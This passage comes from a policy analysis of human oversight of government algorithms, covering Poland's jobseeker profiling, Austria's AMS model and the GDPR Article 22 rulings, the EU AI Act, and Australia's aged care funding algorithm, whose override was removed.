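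Ministry officials tuned the formula to put about 60 per cent of people in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the others, and later changed the target to 70 and 15. The formula did not estimate anyone's chance of finding a job. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) conclude in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the tool failed basic methodological standards, partly because its designers fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of analysis. Much of the discretion in Poland moved to the ministry, whereas in the Dutch student grants office it had moved to system designers. The ministry kept the formula secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won access to it in court.

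### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

The law left the final decision to the counsellor. According to official data that Panoptykon published, counsellors changed the computer's result in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give the ministry's exact figure as 0.58 per cent, and add that 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Both figures can be true because counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014. If each counsellor profiled that many, 0.58 per cent would mean an average of between one and two changes per counsellor. Later figures for the share of results changed were higher but still below 4 per cent.

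Counsellors had to give a written justification to change a profile, but not to accept it. The software also displayed a warning that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system", where the ministry could inspect them. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

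The interviews took 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69 per cent took four minutes or less. One understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day. By comparison, the Allegheny call screeners, who often did not follow the scores when they were wrong, had about half an hour for each report.

The ministry's handbook also told counsellors they could change the result when they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers. This presented the override as a defence against dishonest applicants and gave counsellors little encouragement to use it when the formula had misjudged an honest one.

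Counsellors could also influence the result by rephrasing a question, skipping one whose answer they thought they knew, or choosing among several answers that fitted equally badly. AlgorithmWatch reports that some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. Changing an answer took less time than writing a justification and did not count as an override, so the official override rate understates how much discretion counsellors used. Some used that discretion to make sure homeless people ended up in profile III whatever their score, which cut them off from most support.

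It is hard to say how many profiles counsellors should have changed, because the formula reflected a quota and no independent measure of the right profile existed. But even if only 5 per cent of profiles were clearly unsuitable and every change was an improvement, counsellors would have corrected fewer than one in eight of the unsuitable ones.

*How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish tool, argues that earlier research on human oversight focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. It identifies four kinds of influence on caseworkers: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish evidence supports this view. Even a counsellor with no automation bias had good reasons to accept a doubtful profile, because disagreeing took time needed for the next person in the queue and left a record that a supervisor might question.

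### How the Polish scheme ended

Unemployed people had no separate right of appeal against their profile. The Human Rights Commissioner, Poland's ombudsman, challenged this and the rules on personal data before the Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny). In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed K 53/16* (2018), the Tribunal held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal. But it struck down the provision that let a minister's regulation, rather than an act of parliament, govern how job centres set profiles and what personal data they used. It also notified parliament of gaps in the law on how job centres determined profiles.

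The ruling gave the government 12 months to replace the provision. The government could have kept the system by moving the rules into an act of parliament, but it abolished profiling from 14 June 2019. Its memorandum to the Sejm cites a 2016 survey of 327 job centres, in which 44.6 per cent said that profiling did not help them direct support better and 80.1 per cent wanted the rules changed. The state audit office had also found that many people misunderstood the questions, which could lead to an unsuitable profile.

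Job centres were widely dissatisfied with the tool, yet their staff almost never changed its results. A ministry looking only at the override rate could easily have concluded that the tool was working well.

### Austria's model and the advisers' last word

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed its model to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work from the records of earlier jobseekers. People in the high group had at least a 66 per cent chance of three months' work within the next seven months. Those in the low group had less than a 25 per cent chance of six months' work within two years, and everyone else was in the middle group. The AMS wanted to concentrate its more expensive support on the middle group, where it expected the support to help most. It planned to introduce the system nationwide at the beginning of 2021, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal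 Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*.

*Jedem Arbeitslosen das Seine?*, an essay in the Wiener Zeitung, argues that the model was less of a break with the past than critics thought. Employment offices had long used categories such as age and length of unemployment to target support. Each category implied a forecast of a person's chances, and the model made that forecast explicit. This is a fair point, but an adviser may find it harder to disagree with an explicit forecast about one person than with a broad category.

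The AMS told its advisers to treat the model's result as one piece of information and left the final decision to them. Advisers were to discuss jobseekers' situations with them before agreeing on a support plan. *Ro 2021040010*, a later judgment by Austria's highest administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), records that the AMS had also issued instructions meant to stop advisers from adopting the result without question.

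### The ban and the first ruling

The data protection authority banned the system on 19 August 2020. It found that the AMS lacked a sufficient legal basis for the processing and that the system involved automated decisions prohibited by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. NEGZ's *Nach SCHUFA und AMS-Algorithmus* (2025) describes an exception that matters for public agencies, under which a country may authorise such decisions by law if the law also protects people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) treat the interpretation of Article 22 as central to the Austrian case. The article applies if an adviser merely passes on the computer's result, but not if the adviser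 really makes the decision.

The AMS argued that its advisers had the authority to disagree with the profiling. The data protection authority replied that in individual cases an adviser might still base the decision on the profiling alone. In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban, partly because of the instructions to advisers. The data protection authority appealed, and the AMS did not launch the system.

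### SCHUFA and the final Austrian ruling

While that appeal was pending, the EU's Court of Justice decided the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and sells them to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company gave her the score and a general explanation but kept the details secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

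The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had said a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would be left without an explanation of the score. The bank could not explain it because it had not calculated it, and SCHUFA would not have to because it had not decided anything.

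Article 22 can therefore apply even if an official signs the decision. Two weeks later, Austria's highest administrative court applied the same reasoning to the AMS, although the AMS both calculated the score and made the decision. The court overturned the lower court's ruling and told it to examine how far the advisers' decisions would depend on the model's result.

The lower court again found for the AMS. It held that advisers kept full authority to decide and could use additional information to override the model, so the system did not involve prohibited automated decisions, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR*. The ruling came more than five years after the ban. By then the AMS had deleted all the data, as required, and the project was "definitively dead", VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports.

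The AMS never used the system nationwide, so the court had to rely largely on the rules and instructions. It could not examine how often advisers across Austria would have overridden the system after a year or two of full caseloads. The Polish law also gave the counsellor the final decision, so a court that looked only at the rules might have cleared the Polish system too.

Austria may now take the other route that Article 22 allows. In September 2026 the digital rights group epicenter.works (2026) criticised a government bill to change the country's general law on administrative procedure, saying it would permit fully automated decisions and would not limit them to simple, standardised cases. The Austrian Economic Chamber, which supports the plan, describes it as AI-assisted decisions limited to those cases. An agency that relied on such a law would not have to prove that its staff were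 really deciding, but the law would have to contain adequate safeguards.

### What an agency has to prove

An agency without such a law has to show that its staff's involvement is real, because the GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate compliance. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and oversight must be more than a token gesture. The consultation adds that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

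The override rate alone cannot show whether staff properly check the score, because a low rate can reflect either real agreement or inattention. The agency could record how long staff spend on each case, what other information they consult, and whether managers criticize those who disagree with the score. In Poland, almost all evidence of this kind suggested that caseworkers did little checking.

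As with Eedi's tutors, a direct test would be for the agency to have advisers assess a random sample of jobseekers before seeing the score, and then count how often the advisers switched to the computer's result. The agency could also compare advisers' decisions with and without a score. The fault in Allegheny County accidentally allowed a similar comparison.

An average override rate is not enough to show compliance with Article 22 of the GDPR, which protects individuals. An agency where staff override a tenth of all results may still employ an adviser who never overrides any. The Austrian authority's objection was about such individual cases, and an agency could answer it only with a record of what the adviser considered each time. Advisers using the Polish software had to give reasons only when they disagreed with a profile, so the software recorded no evidence that they had thought about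 the profiles they accepted. Requiring a short reason for every decision would remove this imbalance, though staff could reuse a standard sentence.

The agency also has to show that staff can act on their disagreement. TechDispatch's *Human oversight* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns against assuming that human operators have the authority to decide or suitable means to override a system. Australia's aged care assessment system does not meet this requirement, because assessors may not change the algorithm's result. Poland's system is a harder case, because counsellors had the authority to override the result and a button for doing so, but were discouraged from using them.

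### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates human oversight more directly. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. A system that determines what support a jobseeker can get would probably count as high-risk.

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

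Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act*, their guidance for hospitals, that Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. They add that staff cannot oversee or override a system effectively without understanding its capabilities and potential for errors.

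These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them in amendments passed that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes public benefits and services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products with their own safety rules. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU rule on how much humans must contribute to such decisions.

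The Act might not have covered the Polish tool at all, because its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and the tool added up points that officials had assigned by hand. Yet the tool affected more people than many systems that use machine learning. The Austrian model would be more likely to qualify as AI because it derived its estimates from past records.

If the Act had applied, the Polish counsellors would have formally met some of its conditions, because they had the authority to change a profile and a handbook that explained how. The strongest objection would have been that they lacked the necessary support, since 15 seconds for each question left them little time for oversight. The Act does not specify how much time overseers need, so regulators and courts will have to decide whether a heavy caseload breaches Article 26.

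Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, challenged the reliance on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited or restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to override an algorithm, and others required human involvement to be meaningful.

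Green argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Experiments had shown that people struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, often defer to it, and often make the result worse when they override it. Besides failing to protect people, the policies may do harm. A promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, and when something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who failed to catch the error.

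Poland fits this criticism closely. The ministry could describe profiling as advice because counsellors had the final say, even though the ministry had designed the formula around a quota and kept it secret. Counsellors could not fix these problems by changing individual profiles. Even a perfectly attentive counsellor would have had almost nothing to offer the people in profile III.

Green wanted to shift the burden from front-line staff to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. This is more demanding than the approach of the Austrian court, which accepted the advisers' authority without evidence from nationwide use.

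Green's claim about people's abilities is too general, though. The Allegheny screeners and the second readers in the mammography study by Sossavi and colleagues corrected many errors, and both groups had independent evidence or a real opportunity to examine the material. The better conclusion is that oversight works under some conditions, and that an agency should have to show it has created them. His proposal allows for this, because it requires evidence about oversight rather than banning it.

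Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) point out in *'Team-in-the-loop'* that one person rarely oversees important decisions alone. In a hospital, senior doctors question junior ones, teams discuss treatment plans, and professional bodies and the law of negligence set standards. An individual's poor performance in an experiment may therefore be weak evidence of how well a whole organisation catches errors.

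That is a good argument for hospitals, but job centres had much less of this structure. Polish counsellors usually interviewed people one at a time, sometimes in an open office, and were less willing to make a change if a supervisor might review it. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that hierarchy can also stop junior staff from speaking up. Colleagues improve oversight only if they are as willing to question accepted outputs as rejected ones.

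### Professionals who overrode a fair system

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair.

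The overseers were about as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so they did not prevent discrimination. Those with the fair system made less biased decisions overall, but some overrode its recommendations in ways that matched their own discriminatory preferences. An unrestricted right to override can therefore bring back the prejudice that an algorithm was meant to remove. The Dutch grants officials had used their discretion in the same way, giving women less money, before computers took over the decisions.

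The experiment does not show that agencies should remove people from such decisions. The discriminatory system would also have discriminated if it had decided alone. The participants did not meet applicants or consult colleagues, and they made hiring and lending decisions, which differ from helping someone find work. In interviews afterwards, professionals said that they put their company's interests before fairness and needed guidance on when to override the system. Clear instructions and different incentives might therefore have produced better results.

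Discrimination is also difficult to detect from individual cases. An adviser who meets a single mother in the low group cannot tell whether the model treats single mothers unfairly, but an agency can find out by comparing thousands of results. The Polish audit office found that the scoring rules treated women differently from men, and that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. Individual counsellors would have struggled to establish this from their own interviews, and they could not change the rules.

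*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US courts defer more to agencies that have audited their AI systems for quality, fairness and accuracy. This would give agencies a reason to look for such patterns. However, an audit of the software alone would miss what staff do with its results, and how well staff and system perform together matters more to a jobseeker than the accuracy of either.

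Employment services are increasingly moving towards large language models, according to *Digital Welfare & the Limits of Human Oversight* (Tuite, 2026). These models' recommendations may be harder to check than a score built from 24 answers, which gives agencies a new reason to measure how often caseworkers correct unsuitable profiles. Agencies could measure this before launch. The Polish ministry tested its questionnaire in 24 job centres in 2013 and used the results to adjust the formula to its quota. In the same pilot, it could have included some deliberately unsuitable profiles and counted how many the counsellors corrected, before any profile affected a real person's support.

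## Aged care assessors who cannot change an algorithm's result in Australia

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much government-funded home care older Australians receive under the Support at Home programme. A trained assessor interviews each applicant, and a second person signs the decision. The law does not allow either of them to change the funding level, even if both think it is wrong, whereas Polish counsellors could change a profile but seldom did.

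### From the interview to a funding level

The assessor visits or telephones the older person and enters details of their health, mobility and circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire. It includes 11 established clinical tests that the assessor uses as needed, covering areas such as mobility, depression and incontinence. One algorithm then uses the answers to determine whether the person qualifies for ongoing home support and at what level, and a second uses them to set the person's priority in the queue.

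Support at Home has eight funding levels, ranging from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A one-level error can change a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. Priority also matters because the queue is long. At the end of June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were still waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

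The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, which runs the system, later released internal emails and talking points under freedom of information law. They include *Dot points on override* by Rachel Blackwood (2025), the official in charge of the assessment branch. The talking points describe three layers in the funding algorithm. The first identifies what the person can do, the second takes account of how well they already manage or get help with the rest, and the third considers "compounding factors" that make their care more complex than that of others with similar abilities. The Aged Care Rules 2025, a set of regulations, spell out the first two layers but do not contain the third layer's regression equations, which give each factor a numerical weight.

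The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the algorithm "rules-based", and the department also describes it as a set of rules applied to the assessor's answers. This makes it different from AI systems such as the mammography software or the Nairobi assistant. It still raises the same question of override, because the assessor receives an output, may know something the questionnaire missed, and needs a way to act on that knowledge.

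Under these rules, a funding level may be wrong because an assessor entered a wrong answer, because the software applied the rules incorrectly, or because the rules do not suit the person. Correcting the answers helps only with the first problem. Most of the Australian dispute is about the third, where everyone has followed the rules but the result still looks wrong to the assessor.

### A decision with one permitted answer

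Legally, the funding level is set by an *assessment delegate*, who exercises power on the department's behalf after the assessor has finished. Blackwood explained in an email about two weeks before the launch that delegates approve access to services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act and decide the level under section 78. But the decision on the level must follow criteria in the Rules. According to the talking points, rule 81-10 allows delegates to approve only the ongoing level that the algorithm produces.

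The delegate was therefore the legal decision-maker but could lawfully make only one decision about the level. Under the released documents, delegates and assessors could still recommend short-term help instead, such as restorative care or the end-of-life pathway, or a place in residential care. According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), professionals also still helped prepare the support plan and approve some services, within the limits set by the computer's result.

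The software still had an override function for these other choices. If an assessor used it to change an ongoing level, the system would prompt them for a reason, much as the Polish software did. The department told assessors not to use the function for this. It planned to monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with the organisations that employ the assessors, taking a "supportive and educational approach" at first. Those organisations hold five-year government contracts worth A$1.5 billion in total, so they have a strong reason to make sure their staff follow the guidance.

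The talking points included answers to questions that assessors might ask. One question began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The department answered that assessors use their judgement when they complete the questionnaire. That is true, but their discretion has moved from the result to the answers. Like Polish counsellors, Australian assessors could choose between borderline answers to steer the result, though doing this precisely would be hard without knowing the regression equations.

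### How the override disappeared

Liao writes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance had promised assessors an override. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that the decision to remove it was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The government presented that budget in May 2024, about 18 months before the launch.

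Assessors heard much later, on 31 October 2025, when the department issued a new edition of its assessment manual the day before the launch. It said that staff should not use the override function to move someone from, for example, level 3 to level 4. The department said the change clarified when staff could override the algorithm and followed clear legal guidance. But officials were still agreeing on their wording about overrides in mid-October.

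One explanation is that the department wrote its rules and guidance separately and noticed the conflict late. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was harsher in October 2026, saying the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

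### The case for consistency

The department says the algorithm gives people with similar needs the same funding, which is a serious argument. In Allegheny County, experienced screeners were more likely than new ones to investigate families with the same score, so a family's chance of being investigated depended partly on who took the call. Aged care money is also limited, so if one assessor is generous, people elsewhere in the queue may wait longer. Families who argue well would probably gain the most from an override.

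A fixed formula makes only the calculation consistent. Two assessors can hear the same account and enter different answers, and without an override nobody can compensate for a poor answer later. The Ombudsman found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications it required, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. Such checks are more important when assessors can use their judgement only while entering data.

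The formula may also be consistently wrong. The best test would compare people's assessments with the care they then needed and how well they did with it. The article in the Hindustan Times says there is no public evidence that anyone has done this. Instead, experts used people's answers to estimate how much support each person would need. The article also says that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate, and argues that the errors compound when the tool combines them. The errors could also partly cancel out, so the combined result may be more or less reliable than the separate tests.

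A review released with Blackwood's email describes the trial data available to the department. The consultancy Taylor Fry examined 22,002 assessments from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. Fewer than 3 per cent included the tests for incontinence and depression, probably because few people met the criteria for taking them. Assessors also made little use of the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that these tests were important. This limited use is a reason to check whether the final algorithm misjudges people with dementia, though it is not evidence that the algorithm does.

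Taylor Fry reviewed the data, not the algorithm. It thought it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding, and said its task did not include judging whether the system could operate without a human decision-maker. The department had not yet decided that question. Taylor Fry understood that further testing would help determine how far a human would keep final responsibility.

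The government and its critics later disagreed about whether this testing had taken place. Liao reports evidence to the Senate that the algorithm was never trialled before the rollout. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the department cites the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which it used to adjust the algorithm. Both claims can be true if the department tried out the questions and collected data but never tested the final algorithm under the new law with the override removed. The Ombudsman found that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

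### Objections from designers and assessors

Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, told reporters of her "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm. Her objection carries weight because she does not oppose structured assessment. A questionnaire can remind an assessor to ask about falls or memory and can suggest a level, while leaving the assessor free to notice what it omits.

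Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* quotes assessors who said the system "handcuffs" their professional judgement. At the April hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm and it ignored their qualitative input. The department says assessors collect the information. This takes skill because a proud or confused person may claim to manage well when the state of the kitchen suggests otherwise. But a skilled interviewer also forms an opinion about how much help the person needs, and the system does not use that opinion.

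Motor neurone disease destroys the nerves that control movement, and some people lose the ability to walk or swallow within months. An assessor who knows the disease can foresee this decline, but a questionnaire that records what the person can do today may not capture it. Liao reports that the tool repeatedly underestimated the urgency of such cases. On 3 June 2026, the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease.

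This correction to the rules will help everyone with that diagnosis, including those whose assessor would not have thought to object. An override would have helped the first such patient on the day of the assessment, and a record of overrides would show the department which rules to change. Without that record, the department has to learn of problems from complaints, which favours people with a well-known disease and an active patient group. Social Mag reports that the Ombudsman also criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults.

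### Reviews in place of discretion

An older person who disagrees with the funding level can ask the department in writing to reconsider it within 28 days of receiving the decision. The talking points list this as the remedy when "the client, assessor or delegate" disagrees with the algorithm, but only the client or a registered supporter can make the request. An assessor or delegate who spots a problem therefore depends on the client or supporter to act. Many clients are frail, and they often do not know why the algorithm gave them a particular level. Texas teachers who doubt an essay score also depend on someone else to request a correction, but in their case it is a school district, which has staff and a budget.

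The department received 989 requests for review between November 2025 and early June 2026. It had received 170 in the whole of 2024–25, under the earlier arrangements, so the monthly rate rose roughly tenfold. Publicity and confusion about a new programme may explain some of the increase, but such a large rise suggests that many people thought their result was wrong.

| Outcome by early June 2026 | Requests |
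|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Finalised, but not in any published category | 65 |
| All finalised requests | 606 |
| Not yet finalised | 383 |

The department affirmed or changed the decision in 224 of these cases, and it changed 59 per cent of those 224. The four outcomes Liao gives account for only 541 of the 606 requests the department had finalised. If the department affirmed the decision in all 65 missing cases, the share changed would be 46 per cent, and if it changed the decision in all of them, the share would be 68 per cent.

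None of these figures measures the tool's error rate, because people mostly ask for a review when a result looks wrong, as Texas districts did with essay scores. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate of about 200,000 a year, the department would have completed about 117,000 in those seven months. Fewer than 1 in 100 of these would have led to a review request, and about 1 in 900 to a changed decision. That share doesn't measure the error rate either, because many people with a wrong result never ask for a review, and hardly anyone complains about receiving too much.

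A review may also change a decision when the algorithm has not failed, for example because the assessor entered something incorrectly or the family supplied new medical evidence. An affirmed decision may still be a poor one, because the reviewer presumably has to apply the same rule 81-10 and affirm any level that follows correctly from accurate answers, however unsuitable it seems. A review can therefore correct a mistake in applying the rules, but it may offer little to someone whose circumstances the rules do not fit.

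The delay also matters because a remedy that begins after the decision is of limited use to people who may have only months to live. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during the ten-month wait that the algorithm had rated acceptable. One case cannot show whether faster help would have changed the outcome.

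### Reopened assessments and the override bill

At the launch, a delegate who found an error in an assessment could request a correction within 42 days of the decision. In June 2026 the government made this easier by letting delegates return a completed assessment with errors to the assessor. The assessor could then change the answers, and the algorithm would produce a new result. This helps only when somebody has recorded the wrong information, though it may tempt staff to find an "error" in an assessment whose result they dislike.

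The health minister, Mark Butler, also announced a three-month review of the tool that month, but it excluded human oversight, according to *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026). The opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Senator Anne Ruston, responded with a bill to restore the override. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the department used the tool, and give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm got their result wrong.

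The bill passed the Senate on 2 July, with only the governing Labor party voting against it (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The Greens and Senator Pocock had co-sponsored it with the opposition. But Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives, and the bill has not become law. Ruston urged the government to bring it to a vote in the House. The Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* accuses the government of blocking the bill.

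The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said the bill would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and make people wait around five months longer for care. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated. A$6 billion divided among the 390,000 people with ongoing packages would be about A$15,000 each. The estimate must therefore cover several years or assume that assessors would raise funding on a very large scale. The second assumption would be hard to reconcile with Rae's other statement that only a small number of people have needs the tool fails to capture.

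Concern about cost is still reasonable. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes a bill that would let assessors override the tool if they believed it had underestimated someone's needs or priority. If they corrected only results that were too low, spending would rise even if the algorithm's errors were balanced on average. Assessors also meet the person they are assessing but not the others waiting for care, and refusing a family is unpleasant. Lawmakers could limit the added spending by requiring a written reason and auditing a sample of overrides, or by letting assessors lower a level as well as raise it.

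### The minister's alternative

On the morning of the Senate vote, Rae promised a different remedy. A delegate would be able to refer a case to the System Governor (the head of the department), who could exercise discretion over the result. The government gave more details on 16 October and expects the route to open in January 2027 for people in exceptional circumstances. It will not be available until then, although some reports describe it as already established.

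Ageing Australia, the providers' association, welcomed the plan, which covers both funding levels and priority and applies when a result is "clearly incorrect". That wording could exclude many cases, because a result that is one level too low may cost someone thousands of dollars a year without looking clearly incorrect to an official reading the file. The official will also not have met the client. Duke's remote nurses had the same difficulty with sepsis patients, but they could phone the doctor at the bedside.

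One argument for the plan is that a small central team could treat similar exceptions alike and notice when many referrals stem from the same faulty rule. Results would then be more consistent, as the government wants, than with thousands of separate overrides. How well this works would depend largely on how many cases the team can handle and how quickly. Craig Gear, who heads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called the approach sensible but said it should involve independent advocates, make it clearer how to appeal, and allow for changes in a person's condition after the assessment.

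### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman opened his investigation in April 2026 after a surge in complaints. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible reviews. The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Anderson wrote that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". This finding challenges the department's main argument for removing the override, which was consistency.

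Anderson also found that the public had no adequate explanation of how an assessor's answers became a result, and said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. A year earlier, a departmental official had written that it was "not a black box model". The official meant that experts could examine the algorithm if the department let them, while Anderson was describing what outsiders could see. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use this information to reproduce people's results.

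Two of Anderson's findings refer to the royal commission on Robodebt, a government scheme for calculating welfare debts. ZDNet's *Ombudsman report shows Centrelink's data-matching tool was mostly a waste of time* reports that the scheme averaged people's annual income over fortnights, a method the government later admitted was "legally insufficient". The commission had recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, provide a way to seek review, and publish their business rules and algorithms. It had also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. Anderson found that the department had complied with neither recommendation.

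The most important of the report's ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. Anderson also wanted a full review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, stronger audits and clearer information about how to seek a review. He welcomed the minister's new route but doubted it would be enough. The department only "noted" the recommendation for an override and pointed to the minister's narrower route for complex cases.

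The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. Anderson reportedly said that many outcomes were inappropriate, but that judgement must rest on complaints and examples, as does Ageing Australia's list of more than 150 people with incorrect results. Such cases are good evidence that the system needs a way to make exceptions, but they cannot show how many of its results are wrong.

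Public criticism has fallen mostly on ministers and the department, and little on assessors and delegates, although delegates formally make the decisions. Like the Therac-25 technicians, these staff have no visible chance to prevent the harm. If delegates could override the algorithm's result with their own decision, a family could ask why a particular delegate had not done so, and a delegate with a heavy caseload might struggle to answer.

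### The Senate committee and the independent review

In November 2026 a Senate committee published an interim report on Support at Home with 19 recommendations. The committee urged the government to change the law so that a human could override the algorithms at the point of assessment. This change would go further than the route planned for January, which begins only when a delegate refers a case to the department. The committee's Labor members reserved their comments for the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry until November 2027.

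The government has also announced an independent review of how the algorithms set funding levels and priority, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could start with the question the Ombudsman left open. They could have experienced clinicians assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's result. Differences between the clinicians would show how much consistency might be lost if assessors could override the algorithm. If most clinicians agreed with one another but not with the algorithm, the rules would more probably be at fault.

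Before any change in the law, the department could also try the test suggested for job centres by having assessors record the level they would choose before they see the algorithm's. The records would show how often assessors disagree with the tool, in which direction, and for which conditions. They would give a much better estimate of the cost of an override than the minister's A$6 billion to A$11 billion, though assessors might choose differently once their choices determined funding.
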